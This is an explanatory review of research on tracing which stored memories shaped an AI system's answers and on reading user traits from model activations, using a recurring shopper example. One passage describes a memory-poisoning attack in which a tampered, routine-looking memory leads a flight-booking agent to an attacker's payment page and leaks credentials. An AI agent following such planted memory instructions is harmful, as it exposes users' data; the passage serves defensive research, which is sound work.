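Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, describe a memory system with three formulas. Messages m₁, m₂, …, mₙ arrive one at a time, and Sⱼ is the content of the store after message j:

Sⱼ = U(Sⱼ₋₁, mⱼ)

C = R(Sₙ, q)

â = Q(q, C).

U updates the store, R retrieves the entries C that seem relevant to a question q, and Q is the language model that writes the answer â. Updating includes writing new entries and later merging, summarising or deleting old ones. A memory therefore passes through four stages: the system writes it, may merge it with others, retrieves it, and uses it in an answer.

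Suppose the shopper once wrote in a chat, "I'm ordering a crib for my sister, who is due in May." Some weeks later, the system tells the shopper that they are expecting a child. A mistake at any stage could be responsible:

| Stage | What went wrong | What the model read about the pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| Write | The system stored "the shopper is due in May" | A false entry |
| Merge | It stored the message correctly, then combined it with a note about nappies into "the shopper is preparing for a baby" | A misleading summary |
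| Merge (deletion) | It deleted the entry about the sister to save space | Nothing |
| Retrieve | The entry is intact, but the search returned five others | Nothing |
| Use | The search returned the correct entry, and the model ignored it | The truth |

The shopper sees the same sentence in all five cases. Reading the model's input is enough to recognise the mistake in the last row. Distinguishing a deletion from a failed search also requires checking the store, and distinguishing a bad write from a bad merge requires a record of how the entry changed.

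### Tracing a wrong answer to a stage

Deng and colleagues produced such records by modifying four memory systems to log every operation with its inputs and outputs. One system keeps the whole conversation in the model's input, one stores chunks of raw messages and searches them, and two (Mem0 and EverMemOS) use a language model to extract facts from the messages. The resulting graphs of operations and data average about 2,263 nodes. The systems gave 1,514 wrong answers to questions about long conversations from three public datasets.

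Five of the paper's authors reviewed a sample of these, with three people judging each case, until they had 40 failures for each system. They excluded 67 cases in which the dataset's own answer or evidence was faulty, and 3 in which the automatic grader had misjudged a good answer. For each of the 160 remaining failures, they looked for the earliest decisive fault, meaning an operation that went wrong after every earlier one had gone right, and whose correction would have made the answer correct if every later one had worked perfectly.

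That definition describes a counterfactual test, but the annotators judged each operation by reading it instead of running the test. They did this because correcting an early entry would mean rebuilding the store and replaying what may be hundreds of later interactions, once for every suspect operation. The replay could also mislead, since a later step might fail for an unrelated reason and hide the effect of the correction.

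MemTrace automates this reading. A language model starts from the messages most similar to the question and the correct answer, inspects the operations that processed them, and follows the information forward until it finds a fault. With GPT-5.4, MemTrace identified the right type of error in 54% of cases and the right operation in 38%. A variant that searches the log by keyword found the right operation in 46%, and GPT-5.4 alone, given the latest 600,000 tokens of the log, found it in 19%. With the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, MemTrace found the right operation in only 14% of cases.

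How well each method locates faults depends heavily on the memory system. In Mem0, faults often arise when the system extracts or updates entries. Following the graph with GPT-5.4 located 59% of Mem0's faults, compared with 5% for reading the log in one go. In EverMemOS, following the graph located only 7.5%, while keyword search located 35%.

Automatic diagnoses of this kind are wrong about the operation more often than they are right, but they still carry some information. Mem0's score on seven held-out conversations rose from 59.1% to 66.7% when Deng and colleagues used the diagnoses to choose which of its prompts to rewrite. The same rewriting procedure without the diagnoses lowered the score to 44.7%.

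MemTrace is hard to apply to behavioural inferences mainly because it needs the correct answer to start from, and a shop, for example, rarely knows whether a customer is pregnant. The method also cannot show which memory supported a correct inference. Its current version looks for a single decisive fault, even though two may be jointly responsible.

### Running the model with and without a memory

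Once an entry has reached the model's input, one can test its effect directly. Let f be the model with fixed settings, q a query and M a memory. The test compares

R⁰ = f(q) with R¹ = f(q, M).

*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to decide whether a system should store a memory at all. In its motivating example, a user planning a farewell dinner asks for a restaurant that suits a colleague who doesn't eat meat, and the system stores "user is strictly vegetarian". Three weeks later the user wants a steakhouse for their own birthday, and the assistant removes every beef dish from its suggestions, which it would have had no reason to do without the stored entry.

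A memory may help in one conversation and do harm in another, so ConMem generates three test queries for each memory. The memory should help with the first and is irrelevant to the second. The third changes something, such as the person the request is about, so that applying the memory would be a mistake. One language model compares two answers to each query, one written with the memory and one without, but isn't told which is which. A second model judges whether the memory caused the difference. The memory scores +1 for helping on the relevant query, −0.5 for needless personalisation on the irrelevant one, and −1.5 for a harmful mix-up on the changed one. A memory that helps on the relevant query but causes a harmful mix-up totals −0.5, and ConMem doesn't store it.

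Zhang and colleagues compared these decisions with the choices of real users about 1,079 memories, although a language model wrote the conversations around them. ConMem agreed with the users in 75.2% of cases. Users wanted to keep most of the memories, so storing everything would do only slightly worse, at 72.2%. When the memories users kept and the memories they rejected are given equal weight as groups, ConMem's accuracy is 64.2%, compared with 50% for storing everything. These figures depend on the test queries, the judges and the scoring as well as the with-and-without comparison.

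To apply the test to a past prediction, one would use the actual query. Three details affect what the result means.

The two runs should differ only in the memory, but in ConMem the run with the memory also includes an instruction to use it only when appropriate. Language models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so two runs of the same prompt can give different answers. Zhang and colleagues rely on the second judge to detect this. Repeating each run, or comparing the probabilities of the prediction, would measure how much the answers vary by chance.

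A memory's effect can also depend on the other retrieved entries. ConMem adds one memory to an input that contains no others, but a past prediction may have drawn on several. If two of them are redundant, as the crib and the nappies were, one has to remove both together to see their effect.

### Grading a memory's influence by reading the answer

A memory can also shape an answer to different degrees, and *MemCalib* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. At "Ignore", the memory leaves no specific trace in the answer. At "Bound", it gives limited, local support. At "Control", it determines a main conclusion, constraint or recommendation.

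The levels apply to single propositions, because one stored entry often contains several. For example, an entry might read, "The shopper's sister is due in May and likes wooden toys. The shopper has a greenhouse." If the shopper asks what to buy to go with the crib, the sister's pregnancy should control the answer, her taste in toys might affect one suggestion, and the greenhouse should have no effect.

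The benchmark tests whether models use each proposition at the intended level, with 1,500 examples from health, coding and general assistance. The best model tested, GPT-5.6-SOL, did so for every proposition in 28.4% of its answers. It gave at least one proposition too much influence in 53.3% of answers and at least one too little in 35.8%. Most of the other models also erred more often towards too much influence. Qwen3-8B, a small model, was the exception, underusing at least one proposition in 61.6% of its answers.

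These figures depend on labels from another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which reads each answer and assigns a level to each proposition using written criteria. To check these labels, Cao and colleagues had one person label 150 of the same cases. The person and the model agreed on 96.7% of them, and most of the disagreements were over whether a proposition was Bound or Control. That distinction often matters in explaining an inference, because it separates a memory that influenced the answer from one that decided it.

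The agreement is also weak evidence about causes, because the person and the model both judged the text of the answer. If the answer recommends a wooden rattle, both will probably link it to the sister's taste in toys, but the model might have recommended one without that memory. A memory can also lead a model to leave something out, which is hard to notice in the text. Running the model again without the proposition would address both problems.

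Cao and colleagues do use a counterfactual measure, but in training rather than in grading. They keep the answer y fixed, remove a group of propositions from the memories M to get M̃, and compute for each token

dₜ = ln p(yₜ | x, M, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − ln p(yₜ | x, M̃, y₁…yₜ₋₁),

where x is the query. A positive value means that the removed propositions made the token more likely, and a negative value means that they made it less likely. This takes one extra run and no new answer. Like ContextCite, though, it may give a memory little credit for words that follow from what the model has already written.

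### Word overlap as a cheap substitute

Reruns add up when a system retrieves several entries for every query. Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOIR*, propose a score that needs none. It is the share of a memory's distinct words that also appear in the answer:

τᵢ = (number of distinct words in both the answer and memory i) / (number of distinct words in memory i).

They also describe a counterfactual score, which measures how much the answer changes when the model has to do without memory i.

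Measuring word overlap and removing a memory can give very different results. Suppose the answer is "A baby monitor is a useful present for a new mother". Five of the seven words in the memory "asked whether a baby monitor is useful" appear in the answer, so its overlap score is 0.71. The memory "sister is due in May" shares only the word "is" and scores 0.2. Yet the memory about the sister may be why the answer mentions a present at all, and removing that memory would show whether it is.

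MEMOIR uses the overlap score by default. After each answer, it raises the stored importance of each retrieved entry in proportion to its overlap, with smaller increases for entries lower in the search results. Entries with higher importance then rank higher in later searches. Anand and colleagues tested this on 1,905 question-answer pairs from LoCoMo, a set of long conversations, and measured evidence recall, the share of a question's annotated evidence that appears among the top five retrieved entries. The complete retrieval system's recall was 11.9 percentage points higher than that of a plain similarity search. Adding feedback from the overlap score raised recall by 1.5 points when the system updated importance only after answers in which the model was confident.

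Word overlap helps a little in finding evidence, but that doesn't make it a measure of influence. Evidence recall measures the search, which ends before the model starts to answer. The model can fail to use the right entry even when the search returns it, as happened in all four systems that Deng and colleagues examined. The model might also take the answer from the current input or from its training. A score could correlate with evidence recall simply because some questions are easy. For those questions, the search finds the right entries and the answer repeats their words, whether or not the model needed them.

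Correlation with evidence recall would be an even odder test of the counterfactual score. A memory that misled the model had a large influence but isn't evidence for the correct answer. A good measure of influence should score it highly, and that would weaken the correlation. The way to validate either score is to check whether it predicts how answers change when the memories are removed.

### Attribution while a system is running

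Some systems need to determine a memory's effect before they act on it. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose stored memories an attacker may have tampered with. In its example, an agent that books flights retrieves five memories. One is harmless but looks suspicious because it has unusual wording and high scores for relevance and attention. Another looks routine but contains the address of a payment page that the attacker controls. The agent books the flight and leaks the user's credentials. Only changing the routine-looking memory prevents the leak, so anyone relying on features of the text and attention weights would have picked the wrong memory.

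Testing every memory by counterfactual replay would have found the right one, at the price of five further runs of the booking, each with its own tool calls. A user waiting for a ticket won't accept that delay. DriftGuard runs the replays in advance, on recorded tasks:

1. Restore the state of the agent just before an action.
2. Have a language model rewrite one memory to remove any harmful instruction while keeping its harmless content.
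3. Continue from that point twice, once with the original memory and once with the rewritten one, using the same settings and the same random seed.
4. Record whether the rewriting changed the action, stopped an attack, stopped a violation of the rules or rescued the task. Repeat, and take the majority result for each of the four.

A second model then learns to predict these four results from information available before the action. While the agent runs, that model scores every retrieved memory in one pass, and the system rewrites any memory whose highest predicted risk exceeds a threshold.

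The replays are good evidence about the recorded tasks. The running system's scores are predictions of what a replay would show, and their accuracy depends on how closely new cases resemble the recorded ones. Pan and colleagues designed the method for malicious or misleading memories that redirect an agent's actions, so finding which honest memory led a model to infer a pregnancy would require replays of that kind of case. Each replay changes only one memory, so the method could miss some harm that depends on several memories together. Pan and colleagues cite an attack that spreads its instructions over several harmless-looking fragments.

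### What a retrieval log leaves undetermined

Many memory systems estimate the value of each memory from a log of past retrievals, which takes no extra work to collect. The log records which memories the system retrieved in each episode and whether its answer succeeded. In the single-author preprint *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, Behnam (2026) proves that under a very common retrieval method, no such log can determine those values, however long it is.

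The value of a memory here is its Shapley value, calculated from the success rate averaged over queries. In the simplest case, contributions just add up:

expected success = b + sum of the values θᵢ of the retrieved memories,

where b is the baseline, the success rate with no memories at all.

Behnam's example has four memories and six episodes, one for each possible pair. Six results for four unknown values look like plenty. But every episode retrieves exactly two memories. Add some number s to all four values and subtract 2s from the baseline, and the prediction for memories i and j is

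(b − 2s) + (θᵢ + s) + (θⱼ + s) = b + θᵢ + θⱼ,

the same as before. The table applies this to four memories about the shopper, with made-up figures. The middle column uses s = 0.1 and the last uses s = −0.1.

| | Original values | s = 0.1 | s = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no memories | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| "Sister is due in May" | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| "Asked about prams" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
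| "Lives in a small flat" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| "Has a greenhouse" | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Predicted success with sister and prams | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Predicted success with prams and greenhouse | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Predicted success with sister alone | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The other four pairs also match across the columns, so it is impossible to tell from this log whether the greenhouse memory helps, does nothing or does harm. The ranking is still clear, because the differences between memories are the same in every column. For example, the sister's due date always has a value 0.3 higher than the greenhouse. Only an episode with a different number of memories, like the one in the last row, can distinguish the columns. Behnam adds one episode that retrieves a single memory and one that retrieves three, after which all four values can be identified.

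The general theorem replaces the 2 with any fixed number k. If every episode retrieves exactly k memories, no memory's value is identifiable, however many episodes there are. This remains true if memories also have joint effects. When each outcome is either success or failure and neither is ever certain, two different sets of values produce exactly the same distribution of logs, so no estimation method can be relied on to approach the true value as the log grows.

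Software will still report values. For the example, a standard least-squares routine that returns the smallest numbers consistent with the data would give 0.29, 0.09, 0.09 and −0.01. A reader can't tell from these numbers that the baseline came from the routine rather than the data.

If the system always retrieves two memories together, we can determine at most their combined value from the log. If each question draws on memories that no other question uses, and the system answers it only once, we can determine at most one value in that question's set. Varying k, the number of memories retrieved, doesn't always help, because the top three results for a query are also in the top five, and such nested sets can leave the same ambiguity.

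Behnam checked the logs from 14 standard memory benchmarks in 55 configurations and found no memory with an identifiable value in any of them. Within each store, every episode retrieved the same number of memories, and 12 of the 14 benchmarks also gave each question, document or conversation its own store. The designers built these benchmarks to measure the accuracy of answers. Retrieving a fixed number of memories is adequate for that purpose, but not for working out the value of each memory from the same logs.

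### Retrieving so that the log is informative

Behnam proposes a three-part remedy called LEDGER. It first uses the retrieval counts to work out which values are identifiable, then estimates only those, with confidence intervals, and labels the rest "undetermined". It treats memories that always appear together as one unit. It also changes retrieval so that all queries share one store, the number of retrieved memories varies, and about 40% of each retrieval goes to the least often retrieved of the 20 most similar memories.

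The main experiment used HotpotQA, a set of questions about encyclopedia articles, with all the passages pooled into one store. Retrieving the top three, five or eight results made 0.1% of the memory values identifiable. LEDGER's retrieval raised this to 79.7% across 7,200 episodes. On a smaller version with 100 questions, treating inseparable memories as units raised the share from 81.5% to 99.2%.

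Retrieving less familiar memories means leaving out some that are more similar to the query, which can cost accuracy. The effect differed between datasets:

| Dataset | Share of the evidence that ordinary retrieval already found | Change in accuracy with LEDGER, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 93% | −2.6 (−4.2 to −0.9) |
| LongMemEval | 46% | +0.8 (−1.9 to +3.8) |
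| LoCoMo | 24% | +2.7 (+1.0 to +4.4) |

The loss on HotpotQA came from questions for which ordinary retrieval had already found all the evidence. Accuracy on those questions fell by 6.9 points because LEDGER pushed out some of that evidence. These comparisons leave out the drop in accuracy from sharing a store between questions. On LongMemEval, accuracy was 15.7 points lower with one pooled store than with a separate store for each question. Pooling would be a strange choice for personal memories anyway, since it would mix those of different people. A shop would more naturally keep one store per customer and use it for all of that customer's queries, as LoCoMo does for each conversation.

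An identifiable value can still be wrong. The 79.7% figure depends on the assumption that memories contribute separately, which fails whenever two of them are redundant or only work together. Retrieval also depends on the query, so a memory the system tends to retrieve for easy questions will look valuable. Behnam therefore describes the estimates as associations between retrieval and success unless the choice of memories is unrelated to the query. Nobody has yet replicated the experiments, and none of them involved inferring what a person wants or needs.

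The theorem concerns average values estimated from passive logs, in which nobody intervened in what the system retrieved. Rerunning one query without one memory is still informative. Suppose the figures in the table of four memories are success rates for a single query, and the system retrieved the memories about the sister and the prams. Success is 0.6 whichever column is right. Rerunning the query many times with only the memory about prams would give 0.3, 0.2 or 0.4, depending on the column. The drop from 0.6 is then 0.3, 0.4 or 0.2, which is the value of the sister's due date in that column. The rerun can distinguish the columns when the log cannot because it tests a set of a different size on the same query. For the same reason, Behnam expects the theorem not to apply to methods that fit a model to many random deletions, as ContextCite does. The result of a single rerun holds for that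 query and that set of retrieved memories, which is what an investigator needs to explain one inference about one shopper.

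## What does the model represent about the person internally?

Two models can respond identically to every deletion an investigator tries, even if one inferred a pregnancy and the other only matched the category "baby". Their activations might still differ, because only the first would need to represent the pregnancy. Researchers have therefore tried to read facts about a person from a model's activations, and to change those activations to see whether the model's answers change.

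### Reading a user's traits with a probe

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for representations of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chat model that Meta released in 2023. They found no suitable collection of conversations labelled with these traits, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900. In a typical prompt, they asked for a conversation between an assistant and a male user that reflected the user's gender.

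At each layer, LLaMa2Chat-13B represents every token as a list of 5,120 numbers. Chen and colleagues added the words "I think the age of this user is" to the end of a conversation, took the list h for the last token, and trained a probe of the form

p = σ(θ · h).

Here θ is a list of 5,120 weights, θ · h multiplies θ and h number by number and adds the results, and σ converts the total into a probability. Each probe separates one category, such as "adolescent", from the others. On conversations held back from training, the probes at the best layer were right about age in 98% of cases, gender in 94%, education in 96% and socioeconomic status in 97%.

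The added sentence may affect what these "reading" probes measure. It prompts the model to judge the user's age, which the model might not have done while answering a question about, say, hair styling. Chen and colleagues also trained "control" probes on the activations at the end of the user's last message, without the added sentence. These were right in 91% to 96% of cases.

### Steering

The weights θ also define a direction in the space of activations. The further h lies along it, the more confident the probe is that the user is, for example, an adolescent. Activation steering pushes the activations along such a direction while the model is writing:

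h′ = h + N × v,

where v is the direction and N is the strength of the push. If the answer changes in the expected way, the later layers respond to that direction.

Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each trait, with answers that could reasonably depend on it. The model answered each question twice, with its activations pushed towards opposite categories, such as high and low socioeconomic status. GPT-4 then tried to match each answer to its category. When the pushes used the control probes' directions, it succeeded for 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the trait, where guessing would get about half right. One question was about transport to Hawaii. The model's answer included both direct and connecting flights, but after a push towards low socioeconomic status, it answered that there were no direct flights.

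Directions from the reading probes worked less well, with success rates of 80% to 93%, although these probes identified the traits slightly better. The best direction for reading a trait may therefore not be the one that affects the answers most.

### Separating stated identity from stereotyped topics

GPT-3.5 or LLaMa2Chat wrote the conversations that Chen and colleagues used, after being told to make each one reflect a trait of the user, such as being male. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, object that such users reveal their traits mostly through stereotypes, so the effect of stereotypes can't be isolated. They instead built 14,000 conversations from templates. Some simulated users state a trait at the start ("I am a 16-year-old") and others don't. Independently of this, the six rounds that follow are about either neutral topics, such as bread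 and watching films, or topics stereotypically linked to some group, such as miso soup or beer.

They trained probes on the introductions alone, with an extra category for "no information", then applied them to later parts of the conversations. The models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

When the user stated no race, stereotyped topics strongly shifted the probes' classifications. After conversations on stereotypically Asian topics, the probe on Gemma classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of cases, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and 0%. Yet across all models and groups, at most 2% of answers to direct questions such as "What is my race?" named the stereotyped group.

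Indirect questions sometimes revealed more than direct ones. When asked, after a conversation about stereotypically Asian topics, for a story about the user attending a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Such effects were significant for only some groups and models.

Stating a trait reduced the influence of stereotypes but didn't always remove it. When the topics conflicted with the user's stated gender, the probe on Llama assigned the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases.

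The probes might be responding to the topic of the conversation more than to a belief about the user. A direction that separates "I am Asian" from other introductions may also separate miso soup from bread, because the model learned both associations from the same kinds of text. On neutral conversations, the probes for Llama and Gemma also drifted towards classifying the user as a child. A probe trained on one-line introductions may be unreliable after six rounds of conversation. The story about K-pop is better evidence that the model made an assumption about the user, since it appears in the output.

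Steering towards the stated group worked well. At the end of conversations with conflicting stereotypes, the model gave that group the highest probability among the alternatives in more than 77% of cases. Steering towards "no information", for users who had stated nothing, generally failed, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often than without steering. A direction that separates two kinds of introduction almost perfectly may therefore not have the effect its name suggests when added to the activations.

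### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A probe can score highly just because the answer is obvious from the text. If every simulated adolescent mentions homework, a program that counts words will identify the adolescents without a language model. In the single-author preprint *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points.

The floor is how well one can predict the quantity from a simple description of the input, such as its word counts. The ceiling is how well one could predict it from the full input with the best possible method. Garg calls the gap between them the headroom, and measures how much of it the probe recovers:

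share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Suppose a probe on the recommender's activations predicts with 0.90 accuracy whether shoppers are expecting a child, and the ceiling is 0.95 because some histories are ambiguous (all figures are made up). If predicting from a count of baby products gives 0.80 accuracy, the probe closes 0.10 / 0.15, or 67%, of the gap between that accuracy and the ceiling. If the count gives 0.88, the same probe closes 0.02 / 0.07, or 29%, of the gap.

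For a numerical target T, Garg uses R², the share of the target's variance that a prediction explains. With O for the simple description and I for the full input, the reference points are

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T).

Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in T once O is known, and E averages it over cases.

The headroom can disappear if the simple description already determines nearly everything about the target, which raises the floor, or if the rest of the input reveals little more about it, which lowers the ceiling. The shopper's motive could easily be an example of the second case. If expectant parents and gift buyers bought exactly the same things, no probe on any model could use their purchases to tell them apart.

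Reporting a probe's score without the ceiling can also mislead. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies, and probed them for the total precision of those studies, which depends on a hidden amount of variation between them. On noisier data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling, which Garg could calculate exactly, also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 78% of the headroom before the change and 82% after it, so the lower R² did not show that the model had stopped representing the quantity properly. Similarly, a probe might do worse on histories of three purchases than on histories of thirty only because three purchases reveal less.

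### The floor for user traits

To compute floors for the conversations that Chen and colleagues had released, Garg trained a linear classifier to predict each trait from single words, pairs of neighbouring words and strings of two to four characters, weighted by how distinctive they are. The table compares the classifier's accuracy with that of the published probes.

| Trait | Always guessing the commonest category | Floor (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
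|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scores within the floor's interval, and every control probe scores below the floor. The ceiling is unknown, so Garg sets it to 1, which leaves a gap of only 0.02 to 0.08 between floor and ceiling. The share recovered ranges from 27% for gender to −24% for education, but with such a small gap, tiny differences in score change it a lot, so it is more sensible to compare the raw scores.

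The simulated users' messages alone produced nearly the same floor, so the cues are in what those users wrote. Some of these cues reflect the style of the model that wrote the conversation. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by LLaMa2Chat, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90.

Probes would probably become more accurate in later layers even if the model did no more than collect telling words. At the start of the computation, the numbers for the last token contain little besides that token, and each layer can bring in information from earlier positions. This weakens the argument of Chen and colleagues, who saw such a rise in accuracy and took it as a sign that their probes weren't simply picking up the raw text.

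Garg concludes that the published accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user. A language model could form a definite internal representation of someone's age from the same words that the simple classifier uses. Testing this would require conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the trait. The objection applies only to how accurately probes read traits. Garg's method doesn't test whether a model uses the information a probe can read, so the steering results are still evidence that the directions affect the answers.

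### Probes that clear the floor

Some probes do much better than their floor. In the board game Othello, placing a disc flips any of the opponent's discs trapped between it and another of the player's own discs, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the colours on the board. Other researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, then used probes to look for the state of the board in its activations.

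Garg's most detailed floor for Othello includes who placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but leaves out the flips. It predicts whether a square is black, white or empty with an accuracy of 0.80. A linear probe reaches only 0.74, so it gives no evidence that the model represents anything beyond who placed which disc. If the categories are changed to "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, the floor is 0.81 and a linear probe reaches 0.99. The ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board completely. The probe recovers 92% of the headroom, which here is the effect of the flips.

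The first linear probe failed because it was trained to detect colours, while the model represents ownership in a form that a linear probe can detect. A probe for "expecting a child" might fail in the same way if the recommender represents something like "someone nearby is having a baby". So if a probe doesn't find a concept, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

Another way to check whether a probe beats the floor is to test it on data with different cues. Garg gives an example with probes for whether a statement is true. On sentences comparing two numbers, wording alone predicts the answer with at least 0.97 accuracy. But a wording classifier trained on those sentences gets 0.49 on statements about Spanish-to-English translations, which is chance. The published probes, trained on the same comparisons, reach 0.97 on the translations. The equivalent for the shopper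 would be to train a probe on histories with cribs and nappies and test it on histories with pregnancy books and antenatal classes.

### When a readable quantity goes unused

Even a probe that scores far above its baseline may be detecting information that the later layers don't use, because it is trained to pick up whatever predicts the label. For instance, it might detect the day of the week on which the shopper bought the crib, even though the day had no effect on the recommendation.

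To find out whether the model uses a direction, one can remove it from the activations and continue the computation. If v has length one, the calculation is

h′ = h − (h · v) × v.

If the probability of recommending the monitor stays the same, the recommendation didn't depend on that direction. The model may still have represented the pregnancy elsewhere in its activations, just as the nappies could support the same inference after the crib was deleted. Researchers can also replace some of the activations with the corresponding ones from a run on a different shopper's history.

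Steering tests whether adding to a direction is enough to change the output. For many directions, a strong enough push will change the output in some way. When Neplenbroek and colleagues increased the strength, the answers eventually broke down into just the name of the group. Steering experiments therefore need controls, such as a push of the same size in a random direction and a push along the direction for an unrelated trait.

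### Belief Self-Distillation

In the preprint *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) use such controls. Because a model's belief about a user can be wrong, they train the probe to predict that belief rather than the user's real age or income. To measure the belief, they ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user after each conversation, vary the wording and the order of the options, and average the answers. This gives a probability for each option, such as low, middle or high income.

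The method then looks for a compressed set of numbers that can reproduce these answers:

1. One copy of the model reads the conversation. A matrix A compresses its activations h into a list of 128 numbers, v = A h.
2. Another copy receives a question about the user but no conversation. A matrix B converts v back into activations, which the software adds to those of this copy.
3. Training adjusts A and B, but not the model, until the second copy's answers resemble those the model gave after reading the conversation.

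The second copy never receives the conversation, so it can get information specific to the user only through v. Unlike an ordinary probe, which only has to predict a label, the 128 numbers in v also have to work as part of the model's own computation.

Holmov and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B, using 13 traits and about 58,000 texts, including real conversations. They measured how often steering changed the model's multiple-choice answer about a trait to a chosen alternative. On Llama, this happened in 78% of cases when they steered through v, 21% when they steered through the ordinary activations and 13% with random pushes. Yet probes read the traits slightly better from the ordinary activations than from v, which again shows that a trait can be easy to read from a representation without being easy to steer through it.

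The changes were not very precise. Steering one trait on Llama also changed 37% of the answers about the other twelve, far more than random pushes changed the target. The model may associate the traits with one another, so that changing the inferred income also changes the inferred education, or the method may not separate the traits properly.

The experiments also included the user's inferred intent, meaning whether the model treats the person as well-meaning or hostile. With the text of a request unchanged, altering the part of Llama's activations that represents this intent substantially changed how often the model declined to answer. Random changes of the same size had a much weaker effect, as did changing the inferred gender. The content of the request also affected the answer.

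This is good evidence that something the model infers about the user affects its behaviour, but "intent" may not be the right name for it. The directions for intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and style of interaction were almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 (identical directions would have a similarity of 1). An experiment that pushes along one of them can therefore hardly distinguish its effect from the effects of the other three.

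The study also tested probes trained on explicit statements about the user, similar to those of Neplenbroek and colleagues. On Llama, these probes had an F1 score, averaged over the categories, of 0.99 out of 1 on new explicit statements but 0.43 on natural conversations. The labels for the natural conversations were the model's own multiple-choice answers, so the low score means that two ways of measuring the model's beliefs disagree. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on both kinds of data.

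Holmov and colleagues used random vectors as the lower baseline for their reading scores. They didn't measure how well the words of a conversation alone would predict the multiple-choice answers, so Garg's objection to reading scores applies here too. The steering results don't depend on that comparison.

### Concept directions in life2vec

Researchers can also use probes to study what a model's predictions depend on across many people. In 2023, Savcisens and colleagues trained a model called life2vec on Danish registers. It compresses a person's recorded life events into a single list of numbers, the "person-summary", and uses this to predict outcomes such as whether the person will die within four years.

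Savcisens and colleagues first used gradient saliency, which scores the tokens in one person's record. It doesn't show how the model treats a concept such as mental illness in general, and they call it unreliable for such questions. The individual numbers in a person-summary don't help either, because they may not have any meaning that people would recognise.

They therefore added concept activation vectors. To get the direction for mental illness, one collects the summaries of people with a psychiatric diagnosis and a random sample of other summaries, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The direction v is perpendicular to the boundary that the classifier draws. The next step is to calculate how the predicted probability f changes with a small step along v, which is the gradient of f multiplied by v:

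sensitivity = ∇f(h) · v.

The usual summary score is the share of people for whom moving towards the concept makes the outcome more probable. A score near 1 means that this happens for nearly everyone, and a score near 0 means that the move nearly always makes the outcome less probable. Repeating the procedure with random groups shows what scores to expect by chance.

Directions for high income and managerial jobs pushed the prediction towards survival, while directions for being male, being a skilled worker or having a psychiatric diagnosis pushed it towards death. The researchers got matching results from separate sets of people predicted to survive and to die, and reported that inspecting the model's attention to individual records confirmed these results.

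These results describe the model and don't show that a managerial job prolongs anyone's life. Even as descriptions of the model, they depend on how the compared groups differ. Managers tend to earn more than a random sample of people, so the "manager" direction may be partly an income direction. Most of the concepts correspond to entries in the registers, such as a diagnosis or a type of job. The method could be applied to a latent need, but only with examples of people known to have it.

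### Sparse autoencoders on recommenders

With probes and concept vectors, the investigator has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a set of directions, called features, from the activations alone. It converts a list of activations x into a longer list of feature values z and then tries to rebuild x from them:

z = ReLU(W x + b)

x̂ = W′ z + b′.

W, W′, b and b′ are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises

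‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature values),

so the autoencoder has to rebuild the activations accurately while keeping most features at or near zero. The hope is that each remaining feature will stand for something recognisable.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to two small recommenders, GPTRec and BERT4Rec. These models use the same kind of architecture as language models but predict the next film or song in a person's history. They learned only from sequences of items, without titles, descriptions or genres, so any feature that matches a genre must come from patterns in what people watch or listen to.

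For GPTRec on film ratings, the autoencoder had 2,048 features, with about 102 of them active at each step. It used these 102 features to rebuild only 64 numbers, so the description isn't especially compact. Replacing the original activations with the rebuilt ones barely affected the recommendations.

The researchers labelled the features in two ways. First, they calculated the correlation between each feature's value and whether the film at that step belonged to a given genre. The best feature for horror had a correlation of 0.71, the one for science fiction 0.64 and the one for crime only 0.29. Averaged over all genres, the best feature's correlation was 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best individual number in the original activations. Second, they looked at the histories in which a feature was most active, and found features for Japanese animation, *Star Wars*, films in languages other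 than English and films from the 1980s.

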